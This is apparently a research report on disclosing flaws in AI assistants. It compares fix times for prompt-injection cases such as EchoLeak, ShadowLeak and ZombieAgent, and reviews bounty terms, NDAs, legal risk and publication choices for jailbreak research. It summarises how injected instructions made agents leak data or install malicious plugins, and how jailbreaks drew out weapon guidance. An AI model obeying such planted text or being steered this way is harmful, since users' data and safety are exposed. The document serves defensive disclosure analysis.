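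*Plugin4Shell*, by the security startup AIR, describes another 2026 flaw, which affected Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini. An attacker could replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one, which the coding agent would then install automatically. AIR says that the marketplaces distributing the plugins cannot fix the flaw and that users have to update their agents. A vendor's fix time therefore leaves out the patch gap, the period after a fix is released when users are still exposed because they haven't installed it.

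### The dates compared

The table adds two cases. One is a flaw in ChatGPT's memory feature, which the security company Tenable tried to report in December 2024. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes the other, a leak that lets someone watching encrypted traffic guess the topic of a chat. Intervals are in days. A range means the exact day is unknown, and a dash means there is no date to calculate with.

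| Case | Reported | Acknowledged | Fixed | Published | Fix time | Disclosure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini invitations | 22 Feb 2025 | By 6 Mar 2025 | By 26 June 2025 | After 26 June 2025 | At most 124 | More than 124 |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Jan 2025 | — | Attempt in April; complete by 11 June 2025 | 11 June 2025 | About 5 months | 131–161 |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | 18 June 2025 | 3 Sept 2025 | Early Aug 2025 | 18 Sept 2025 | 44–53 | 92 |
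| Comet, page summaries | 25 July 2025 | 27 July 2025 | Partly on 27 July; apparently on 13 Aug 2025 | 20 Aug 2025 | 2 or 19, both incomplete | 26 |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | 26 Sept 2025 | 30 Sept 2025, by Bugcrowd | 16 Dec 2025 | 8 Jan 2026 | 81 | 104 |
| Notion AI | 24 Dec 2025 | 8 Jan 2026, after a rejection | 8 Jan 2026 | 7 Jan 2026 | 15 | 14 |
| Claude file uploads | 25 Oct 2025 | — | Still open at Cowork's launch, 13 Jan 2026 | 15 Jan 2026, by another team | More than 80 | — |
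| ChatGPT memory | 23 Dec 2024, request for a contact | — | Open in Tenable's advisory | — | — | — |
| Claude Code workflows | — | — | Several patches | Aug 2026 | — | — |
| Plugin4Shell (four coding agents) | — | — | Requires users to update | 2026 | — | — |
| Whisper Leak (28 models) | — | — | Initial, partial countermeasures | 2025 | — | — |

### When the clock starts and stops

It can be unclear which day counts as the day the finder reported the flaw, the obvious date to start counting from. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* starts its timeline with a request for a security contact, which produced an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd. Tenable could reasonably count from that day, and OpenAI from the day it received a description of the flaw. For ZombieAgent, the count could start with the submission to Bugcrowd or with the handover to OpenAI four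 days later. Between those dates, Radware also sent Bugcrowd an improved version of the attack, and a vendor might argue that this was the report it had to answer.

IBM's coding agent, Bob, is not in the table because PromptArmor and IBM disagree on the starting date. When PromptArmor's findings about Bob became public in January 2026, IBM said it had no record of anyone notifying it directly, according to Breached.company.

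Users were at risk from the time the vendor released the vulnerable feature, perhaps months before anyone reported the flaw, so none of these starting points covers the whole period. Aim spent about three months examining Copilot before it found EchoLeak, and an attacker could have been doing the same work. Fix time measures how quickly a vendor reacts to a report, which is useful for setting a deadline, but it is a poor measure of total exposure.

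The end date of a fix is harder to define than the start date. A vendor can count a flaw as fixed when a change goes live, when the reported attack no longer works, or when reasonable variants of the attack no longer work either. Perplexity met the first standard in two days and seemed to meet the second in 19, but it had not met the third when Brave tested again after publication. Microsoft's April change to Copilot also meets the first standard but not the third.

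The most useful date for a finder is probably when someone outside the vendor tried the original attack and several variations, and none worked. This is a lower standard than fixing the design. Gruss attributed EchoLeak to assistants handling trusted and untrusted text together, and said that a lasting solution would require either added controls or a new design. If a fix had to remove that cause, none of the prompt injections in the table would count as fixed yet.

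A remedy for a jailbreak, such as Anthropic's extra classifier for Claude Fable 5, only makes the jailbreak succeed less often, so the finder and the vendor need to agree beforehand on what success rate counts as fixed. The same problem arises with Whisper Leak. McDonald and Bar Or tested three mitigations, and each weakened the attack without fully preventing it.

A later attack can succeed despite an earlier fix, and no neutral rule determines whether to reopen the old case or start a new one. A workable test is whether the new attack defeats the fix or avoids it altogether. By that test, the part of ZombieAgent that defeated OpenAI's rule on web addresses continues ShadowLeak, while planting instructions in memory is a new flaw. The Comet screenshots are harder to classify because the hidden text arrived by a new route but exploited the same failure to separate a user's request from other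 text.

### Where the days went

Only Notion's delay can be split into clear stages. The company rejected the report after five days, PromptArmor published nine days later, and the fix followed within a day. Deciding whether there was a flaw therefore took up 14 of the 15 days. A dispute like this can make a deadline nearly useless for measuring how long a repair takes, because a vendor that has closed a report is not working on a repair.

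Triage, the sorting and checking of reports, accounts for some of the delay in fixing ZombieAgent. Bugcrowd took four days to confirm the attack. No progress was recorded for the next 28 days, until Radware asked about the report, and the fix came 49 days after that. OpenAI may have been working on a repair for all of the 77 days it had the report, or the report may have sat in a queue for the first month, as a finder who hears nothing for four weeks will naturally suspect.

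Engineering work clearly contributed to the repair times for Comet and EchoLeak. After Brave showed that the first fix was incomplete, Perplexity needed another 16 days to produce one that passed Brave's tests. Microsoft first attempted a fix in April and finished the repair in May or June. Both companies spent a good part of the time on the second attempt, so a shorter deadline might mainly have led them to release the incomplete fix sooner.

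OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak about a month before it told Radware, the company that had reported the flaw. The delay did not expose users to the original attack, but it could have held up publication, and it meant Radware found out later which defence to test next.

Breached.company reports that Anthropic built Cowork in a week and a half and argues that the company put speed of development ahead of repairing the Claude file-upload flaw. That is an outsider's inference, and Anthropic may have judged the risk acceptable or the repair difficult. The 80 days don't show how long a repair would have taken.

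A vendor can act much faster if it is willing to turn off a feature temporarily. When PromptArmor reported similar leaks in the email assistant Superhuman, the vendor treated them as a security incident and disabled the vulnerable features, according to Breached.company. PromptArmor ranked the response among the best it had seen, but the fix time can't be calculated without a report date.

### What range the cases support

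All six cases with usable fix times are prompt injections in assistants that the vendor can update centrally or nearly so. The evidence suggests that such flaws take roughly two weeks to five months to fix. Four of the six were fixed in under 90 days, if one counts Comet's August patch as a fix. EchoLeak almost certainly took longer than 90 days, and Gemini could have taken more or less.

For comparison, vendors fixed about 85% of the ordinary software bugs that Project Zero reported within 90 days. The figure for the assistants is five out of six, or 83%, if Gemini counts as a success. The similarity is almost meaningless, because a single case moves the assistant figure by 17 percentage points. Project Zero also counted all of its reports over a period, whereas the assistant cases are the ones that somebody chose to write about.

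An average would be misleading even for these few cases, because it depends on which dates are used. The fixes for Comet, ShadowLeak and EchoLeak took 2, 44 and 60 days, an average of 35, if each is counted to the earliest possible date for a first fix. The figures are 26, 77 and 161 days, an average of 88, if the count runs instead to Comet's publication, OpenAI's notice to Radware and the last possible date for EchoLeak. A 60-day deadline would look comfortable based on the first average, but even 90 days would look tight based on the second.

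The table does not support a range for other kinds of flaw. The coding-agent cases show that a fix may take several patches and may depend on users installing an update, but they don't show how long the fixes took. Whisper Leak has a partial remedy and no fix date. None of the dated cases is a jailbreak, so a deadline for jailbreaks based on these figures would rest on data about other kinds of flaw.

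The selection of cases could bias the range in either direction. Vendors presumably fix many routine flaws quickly, and most of these fixes go unpublished, which would make vendors look slower than they usually are. But flaws that have gone unfixed for a year may still be under embargo, and their absence would make vendors look faster. The number of missing reports of each kind is unknown, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

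Most of the finders also had something to sell. Aim offered its clients protection against flaws like EchoLeak, Radware advertised a security product for AI agents beneath its findings, and Brave was developing a rival to Comet. AIR used its page on Plugin4Shell to offer demonstrations and announce that it had just launched publicly. This gave the finders a reason to pick dramatic flaws and describe them dramatically. Their dates are probably less distorted, because the vendor has its own record of when a report arrived and could contradict a false date.

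Vendors could settle much of this by publishing their own dates, but in these cases they mostly did not. Microsoft told a journalist that EchoLeak was fixed without saying when, Google listed its Gemini defences without dating them, and OpenAI did not tell even the finder when it fixed ShadowLeak. Four dates per flaw would be enough: when the report arrived, when the vendor reproduced the flaw, when the first change went live, and when an outside test last failed to break the fix.

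## Where can a flaw be reported, and on what terms?

More than a third of AI vendors have no public channel for reporting flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. They chose the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each policy on the company's website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found that 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address or something similar.

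The remaining 96 companies, 36% of the sample, had no reporting channel. Piao and colleagues concede that they may have missed some channels, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably miss those too. Missing channels are much less common among the best-known products. Only 8% of the companies that supply AI models lacked one, compared with 68% of those that sell data science platforms. Someone who finds a flaw in a leading chatbot can therefore nearly always report it, but the vendor may not accept that it is a flaw.

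Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The study calculated the acceptance rate for each flaw only from the times a policy mentioned it, which is a much smaller base. Prompt injection, for example, has an acceptance rate of 71%, but at most 4% of all the vendors said in writing that they would accept reports of it.

| Finding | Mentions in policies | Accepted | Share of mentions | Share of all 264 vendors, at most |
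|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% | 3% |
| Model stealing | 10 | 9 | 90% | 3% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% | 4% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% | 4% |
| Jailbreak | 11 | 3 | 27% | 1% |
| False statements by the model | 7 | 1 | 14% | Under 1% |

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws they had defined by the damage caused, such as exposed data, and less willing to accept those they had defined by the attack technique. So a finder is probably better off reporting that an email can make the assistant leak a mailbox than reporting "a prompt injection".

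Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors explain how to report AI flaws. The 115 silent vendors have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies for AI. Of the 103 restrictive vendors, 96 have no channel and seven refuse AI reports. These categories are approximate, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, more than the 48 vendors that mentioned AI risks.

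The labels can also mislead. A vendor with no AI rules in its policy may still fix AI flaws, as the coding tool Cursor did when it patched a prompt injection. Eight of the proactive vendors offered only a separate, unpaid channel for reporting AI problems. OpenAI was one of the eight when the study's data ended in August 2025, but its terms have since changed.

### Terms for software flaws and prompt injection

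OpenAI has a security bounty for ordinary software flaws and, since March 2026, a safety bounty for other ways its products can cause harm. OpenAI (2026) accepts prompt injection in the safety bounty if an attacker's text can take over another person's agent and make it leak sensitive data or do something harmful. The attack has to work at least half the time. That threshold keeps OpenAI's staff from spending time on flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a hidden instruction that works one time in ten could still take over about 100 of every 1,000 assistants that read it. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

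Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme on 7 May 2026 and directed finders to its paid bounty, which covers infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, harmful content or false statements by the model. Anthropic does not mention prompt injection by name in the bounty's rules, so a finder has to argue that the fault lies in the code and not just in the model's answer. Anthropic also warns that it is reworking how Claude Code asks permission to run commands and will probably close new reports of ways around the current permission prompt as duplicates, so a finder could report a real, unfixed flaw and receive no payment.

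Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. OpenAI (2025) aims to do the same. It published that target in November 2025, some months after it had taken 11 weeks to acknowledge the ShadowLeak flaw. Neither company commits to fixing flaws by a set date.

That omission matters because both companies tie publication to their own consent. Anthropic says it fully supports finders' right to publish, but asks them to stay silent until it gives written permission. OpenAI asks for silence while it works on a fix and offers to agree on a timeline afterwards. In its bounty rules of July 2024, OpenAI said it aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of a report, but it did not guarantee this. A slow vendor can use terms like these to postpone publication for as long as the repair takes, which was Google's complaint about "responsible disclosure" in 2010.

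A finder who followed Project Zero's practice and published on day 90 regardless would break these rules. Announcing the date in the first report may be acceptable, since Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks finders to include any plans to publish. But Anthropic and OpenAI both require reports to come without conditions, and neither explains whether a fixed date is a condition. It is also unclear whether their rules allow a finder to publish after a report is rejected, as PromptArmor did with its Notion finding nine days after Notion closed the report.

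The finder's article may be the only public record of a flaw. OpenAI generally does not assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, so most flaws in ChatGPT would never appear in the public CVE catalogue, even after a fix.

Piao and colleagues rated Google, Microsoft and Meta among the nine vendors most supportive of AI reports in 2025. Microsoft published a table of severity ratings for AI flaws, Meta listed the factors that reduce a payment, and Google had a separate programme for ways to abuse its products. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which cover matters such as stolen company data and access to other users' accounts. SpaceXAI tells finders to email model problems to its safety team instead.

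### Two sets of rules for jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but only through programmes that require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Both companies want universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer a set of dangerous biology questions. The finder has to apply and, if accepted, sign the NDA.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which was for an earlier model, places all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000, on a sliding scale that the company sets with an internal rubric. Participants may say they took part but may not disclose any jailbreak, even a fixed one, without Anthropic's consent.

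Anthropic has different terms for cyber jailbreaks. After the US government reportedly prompted it to suspend Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model and published a draft scale for rating their severity. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected vendors. The programme does not pay for reports.

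| Programme | What it accepts | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Software flaws | Up to $20,000 in July 2024 | With OpenAI's authorisation |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Prompt injection that works at least half the time, and other harm by agents | Up to $7,500 | Not covered in the announcement |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal biological jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | NDA |
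| Anthropic bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Yes | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal biological jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, from anyone | None | After agreeing on the timing |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the two confidential bounties cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' published terms mention only biology. Somebody who gets an assistant to explain how to make a chemical weapon may therefore have no paid programme to enter.

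### Are the NDAs justified?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than the public. If a finder can never discuss a jailbreak, nobody outside the company learns whether it was fixed or how long that took. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a finder may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's bug bounty, in which the company promises never to restrict reports to other organisations.

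They also object to undisclosed grading rubrics, because a finder who hasn't seen the rubric cannot show that a company scored a successful attack too low. Even Gleave's FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, finds that developers dispute the severity of flaws, decide on their own when to fix them and do not guarantee that they will act on a finding.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the dangerous answers, because nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once they are online, whereas a vendor can block a jailbreak. The test questions deserve some protection too, since an attacker may learn from them which steps are likely to be hardest. There is also a reason to withhold the method for a while after a fix, because readers might use it to work out variants that the fix missed.

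None of this requires permanent silence about a jailbreak that no longer works, or about a company taking six months to deal with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that covers harmful answers and full prompts but lets the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. It would also allow reports to governments and to other affected companies. This seems a better balance, although "general terms" would need careful definition, because a one-sentence description can reveal a simple jailbreak.

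Anthropic chose open terms for cyber jailbreaks and confidential ones for biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 episode, and the timing fits. But the risks also differ. Anthropic points out that when researchers find and responsibly disclose software flaws, defenders generally gain more than attackers because they learn what to fix. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that people can install the next day. That could justify stricter rules for biological answers, but it does not explain why people who find jailbreaks must stay silent about them even after they are fixed.

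### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks from ordinary bounties

In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, the most common reasons vendors gave were that a reported behaviour had no demonstrable security impact or was expected of the model. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may not be feasible to prevent completely. Meta objected to problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. OpenAI said that model safety problems are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

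Google has also said that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for content problems because they need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this reply, while Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks support Google's position. Google is probably right that it can't eliminate jailbreaks by a given date, but it could still use a report to block a newly discovered one.

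A better argument for excluding jailbreaks is the volume of reports. Anyone can make a chatbot swear, and a company that paid for every example would receive more reports than it could handle. OpenAI, for instance, excludes rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine. But it could filter reports to an open jailbreak programme in the same way, by accepting only universal jailbreaks or those that produce seriously dangerous help.

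### Reports without an answer

A finder who has a jailbreak and no place in a bounty usually has to use an email address or a feedback form. The experience of one researcher, who reported the same kind of jailbreak to three companies in spring 2026, shows how much the result can vary. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, gives this record:

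- *OpenAI* received a report through its content form on 20 May. It replied within days, asked for details and passed them to the responsible teams.
- *Anthropic* received reports at its user-safety address in April and again on 20 May, but gave no meaningful feedback. Rivasseau then wrote to individual researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. One answered and promised to circulate the findings.
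- *Google* received two reports through Gemini's feedback tool on 20 May and did not reply.

The address Rivasseau used may partly explain the trouble with Anthropic. The company's website policy directs jailbreak reports to that user-safety address, but its bug bounty rules list a different one. Rivasseau found no other route, which suggests the second address was not easy to find.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot describe the method used to get it, and receives no acknowledgement. A second form, for unlawful content, carries a warning that Google may not act on the report.

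These are the experiences of two people who reported flaws, and a company may fix a flaw without telling the person who found it, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak. Still, a finder who hears nothing from the company cannot plan publication.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may prefer not to answer reports because a record of a known risk could help someone sue them for negligence. They cite legal scholars who raised this concern in 2024, and OpenAI's support in April 2026, later withdrawn, for a bill limiting developers' liability. This shows that companies worry about liability, but not that the worry is why the emails went unanswered. Ignoring a report might not help a company much in court, because the finder still has a dated copy.

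In joint advice dated 2 September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute had already described what a good programme for such reports would need. They want a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success, and developers to deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* explains that they also want reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique reference numbers.

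By these standards, OpenAI's 50% threshold is clear, Anthropic's rubric is unclear because it is unpublished, and Google's feedback button fails on tracking. The two agencies also warn that sorting reports takes a lot of work and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They leave open how public such programmes should be, which is the main point in dispute over the NDAs.

### The researcher's legal position

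Most of the legal risk begins with the vendor's terms of service. Trying to get harmful answers out of an assistant breaks developers' usage policies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, and a vendor can close the researcher's account without going to court. Losing the account is probably the most likely penalty, and it is serious for someone who tests assistants for a living. That risk gives researchers a reason to stay silent or publish under another name.

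The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to information on a computer do not break this law merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account is therefore probably safe, although the court left open whether a company's written terms can limit authorisation. Someone who uses a prompt injection to read a stranger's mailbox faces much more legal risk. Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Researchers can lower the risk by attacking only their own accounts, as Nassi and colleagues did with Gemini.

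US copyright law also bans people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software (Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act). The Librarian of Congress grants three-year exemptions, and the one for good-faith security research is now under review. It covers devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, and other people's computers only if the owner or operator authorises the test. It could protect someone who examines a coding agent on their own laptop, but a researcher testing an assistant on the vendor's servers would still need the vendor's permission.

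In 2024 researchers asked for a separate exemption for testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress refused, after the Copyright Office had concluded that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' terms and account rules. If the Office is right, changing those terms would help more than a wider exemption.

A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. Anthropic offers this protection to people who follow its policy, but it alone decides who has done so, and it does not promise to leave their accounts open. It also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, so it is unclear whether the promise covers them. OpenAI's July 2024 rules were clearer. They offered no payment for jailbreaks but extended the safe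 harbour to research on them. No vendor's promise binds a prosecutor or another company whose product the researcher also tested.

These terms make reporting fairly attractive to someone who has found a reliable prompt injection in ChatGPT. OpenAI may pay for the report, and the main drawback is losing some control over the publication date. Someone who reports a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 won't be paid but can expect to publish.

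Someone who finds a biological jailbreak can apply for a large reward and accept a lasting NDA, or send an email that may go unanswered and remain free to speak publicly. The NDA therefore tends to keep the people most likely to complain publicly about a slow fix out of the reward program. Some finders may sell the jailbreak instead, a risk that Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Anthropic itself has raised.

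Someone who has emailed a company about a chemical-weapon jailbreak and heard nothing is in the worst position. Publishing the method could endanger people, and the finder could lose their account by testing further to strengthen the report. Saying nothing more is safest for the finder, but the jailbreak still works for anyone else who discovers it.

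## When have researchers published, and how much have they held back?

Between July 2023 and March 2024, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind co-wrote three papers on attacks against commercial AI models. They and their coauthors waited a fixed 90 days before publishing one, published another after the vendors had changed their products, and gave the companies only a few days' notice of the third. Because the same two people took part in all three decisions within eight months, the differences in timing probably had more to do with the flaws than with the researchers' principles. Later researchers have borrowed from all three approaches and added their own.

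### Waiting a fixed period

Language models memorise some of their training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that one odd request made ChatGPT drop its usual chat style and reproduce such text word for word. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200, and the output often included real email addresses and phone numbers.

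*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* gives the dates of the team's discovery and disclosure. Nasr noticed ChatGPT's strange behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on an unrelated paper, and on 31 July the team realised that the output was training text. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also sent drafts to the makers of the open models they had studied.

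The best argument for a fixed period is that the vendor and the finder don't have to agree on anything later. The vendor knows the date from the start, and the finder can publish without the vendor's permission or a shared view of whether the repair is good enough. Nasr and colleagues followed what they called standard disclosure timelines, without arguing for 90 days in particular. They published because developers needed a warning not to use language models for privacy-sensitive purposes without extreme safeguards, and that warning was worth giving whether or not OpenAI had dealt with this one request.

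After the 90 days, the researchers held back very little, publishing the exact request and 100 of the longest passages they had recovered. By then the request seems to have stopped working. A 404 Media reporter tried it for *Google Researchers Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* and got a refusal.

It is less clear how much the embargo protected anyone. According to a footnote in the paper, several other people found the same trick in early August, and at least one posted about it publicly, before OpenAI received the report. They did not realise that the text came from the training data. The trick was therefore public for the whole 90 days, and the team kept secret only that it revealed training data. This secrecy still gave some protection, because an attacker looking for personal data had no obvious reason to try the trick.

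A 90-day wait was long enough for OpenAI to block the request, but the team expected the memorisation itself to be much harder to fix. They pointed out that blocking the request would leave the memorised text in the model, where another request might reach it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the work, reported two attacks that recover training text from models trained to behave as assistants.

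### Waiting until the vendor has changed the product

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could use the answers to ordinary queries to reconstruct the final layer of a commercial model, which the vendor had kept secret. A layer is one of the blocks of numbers that make up a model. Reconstructing it cost under $20 for two of OpenAI's older models. For GPT-3.5, the researchers recovered only the layer's width, which is a rough clue to the size of the whole model, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under $2,000.

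The researchers who extracted part of OpenAI's models were unusually careful. They got OpenAI's approval first, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and also several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team's shorter account, they sent the notices in December 2023. Google changed its service after the standard 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month. It explained the method in full but left out the size of GPT-3.5, under the team's agreement with OpenAI.

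Waiting for the vendor makes most sense when the flaw is easy to fix and early publication would not help users, and both were true here. The attack relied on customers being able to combine two options in the vendors' programming interfaces, so Google and OpenAI restricted the combination. Anthropic had never offered one of the options and was not vulnerable. Users had nothing to switch off, so an early warning would not have helped them.

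The case does not show what the researchers would have done if OpenAI had refused to act. The 90 days ran out at about the time the changes arrived, so a strict deadline would have led to nearly the same publication date. The team was also well placed to get cooperation, because one author worked at OpenAI and several at Google DeepMind. Someone who has to report a flaw through a feedback button cannot count on advance permission or a confirmed fix, and could wait indefinitely.

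*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) handled a similar theft differently. The researchers had cheaply copied OpenAI and Cohere models that turn text into numbers for search engines. They told both companies a little over a month before publishing and did not make publication conditional on a fix. They kept the copied models and the training code private, but offered access to researchers who asked. They acknowledged the companies' legitimate interest in profiting from their models, but thought that nobody could study defences until people knew the theft was possible. Withholding the code partly made up for the short notice, since a reader would have to repeat much of the work to copy a model.

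### A few days' notice

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which describes a method for generating jailbreaks automatically, and released the code. They developed the jailbreaks on open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and found that many also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The companies heard about the method earlier that week, according to The New York Times' *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023). The researchers gave them notice of the publication but did not offer to wait for a fix. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison reported that he tried one of the published jailbreaks on ChatGPT on the day of the release and it worked.

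Zou and colleagues published in full, arguing that the techniques were straightforward, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would have found them. They expected the extra harm to be small "for the time being" because people were already sharing handmade jailbreaks online. But for the examples on their website, they chose requests vague enough that the answers would do relatively little damage.

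A longer embargo would also have had no obvious end. The method could produce a virtually unlimited number of jailbreaks. The team doubted that vendors could ever block them all, because researchers had struggled with a similar problem in image recognition for ten years. After 90 days, OpenAI might have blocked the strings in the paper and told customers it had fixed the flaw. Meanwhile, businesses would have been connecting assistants to their tools without knowing how weak the safeguards were.

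That is a good argument against waiting for a complete fix, but a partial fix can be worth a few weeks' wait. Zou and colleagues could not have relied on the retraining method that Peng and colleagues published in 2024, but someone who finds a new family of jailbreaks today can give the vendor a few examples and time to retrain its classifier.

The claim that publishing does little extra harm is also weaker now than when it was made. Zou and colleagues expected the risk to grow as assistants began to take actions on their own, and assistants now read mail, run code and operate browsers. A new jailbreak also adds more to what attackers can already do as safeguards against ordinary jailbreaks improve.

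### Publishing after the vendor has gone quiet

In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report on a flaw in an AI product almost every day, under the title "Month of AI Bugs". The format goes back to 2006, when another researcher did the same for web browsers. Most of Rehberger's reports were about coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin, and most involved prompt injection. Rehberger had reported the flaws to the vendors before publishing. Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw in August. Cognition, which makes Devin, had acknowledged a report in April but still had not confirmed a fix about 120 days later, when Rehberger published it.

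After four months without a repair, publishing is the only way a finder can still put pressure on the company, and users have gone all that time without a warning. A series of reports can also show that a weakness is widespread, which a single report can't. When one person finds much the same weakness in a dozen products from different companies, the cause is probably the way people build coding agents rather than one company's carelessness. Employers can respond by limiting what any coding agent may do.

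A themed month is a rather arbitrary deadline, though. The finder will have reported the flaws on different dates, so some vendors get much more time than others. Publishing an unfixed flaw is also easier to defend when the vendor ignored the report than when it is slowly working on a fix, and a daily schedule makes it harder for readers to tell these cases apart.

Publishing can prompt a company to respond. In May 2025 another researcher told OpenAI about what looked like a leak of other users' data, received only an automatic acknowledgement, and posted a public warning after 47 days. OpenAI's security team replied the next morning that the model had received an empty input and made up the text, and that a fix was already live. The researcher apologised. A reply in June would have prevented the false alarm.

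### What recent papers hold back

Researchers now often publish a method while withholding the prompts it produced. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) planned to release its attack code and trained models without restriction, because the researchers considered the method simple and wanted others to be able to repeat the tests. It planned to withhold the collection of attack prompts, since anyone can use a prompt without technical skill or computing power. This is a sensible barrier, because people who can only copy and paste can't run research code by themselves. But the barrier is lower than it used to be, because a coding agent can now set up and run published code for them.

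*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), which tests three leading models, also withholds the prompts that worked and two of the five harmful goals. Researchers can ask the author for the full material. Owiredu-Ashley reasons that the exact wording would help attackers without adding much for researchers, and that the general framings that worked were already in the literature. Yet the paper's list of released items includes a language model trained to write such prompts. Anyone with the hardware to run it could produce new ones, so withholding the originals protects less than it seems to.

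Owiredu-Ashley told none of the three vendors before publishing, on the grounds that the class of jailbreak was widely known and the test had found no new technical vulnerability. This is the best reason for skipping notice, because an embargo on something everybody knows would protect nobody. It justifies publishing without delay, but it does little to justify not contacting the vendors at all. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI surely knew that such framings exist, but they may not have known which ones still worked on their current models. They could have used the withheld prompts to retrain a classifier. Sending the prompts would have taken one email to each company, though Rivasseau's experience suggests that some of the emails might have gone unanswered.

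Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, made nearly the opposite choices about PAST2HARM, a jailbreak for image generators. Mukhopadhyay notified OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI before submitting the paper, but published without confirmation that any of them had fixed the flaw. The release includes all the jailbreak prompts but only some of the images. Vetted researchers can get the other images under an agreement on how they will use them.

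Withholding the images is reasonable, since some of them are harmful no matter who sees them. The case for releasing the prompts is that they help developers train and test their safeguards, but developers could also have received them privately. According to the ethics statement, the paper describes the reworded prompts only "at a high level of abstraction", which is hard to reconcile with releasing all of them.

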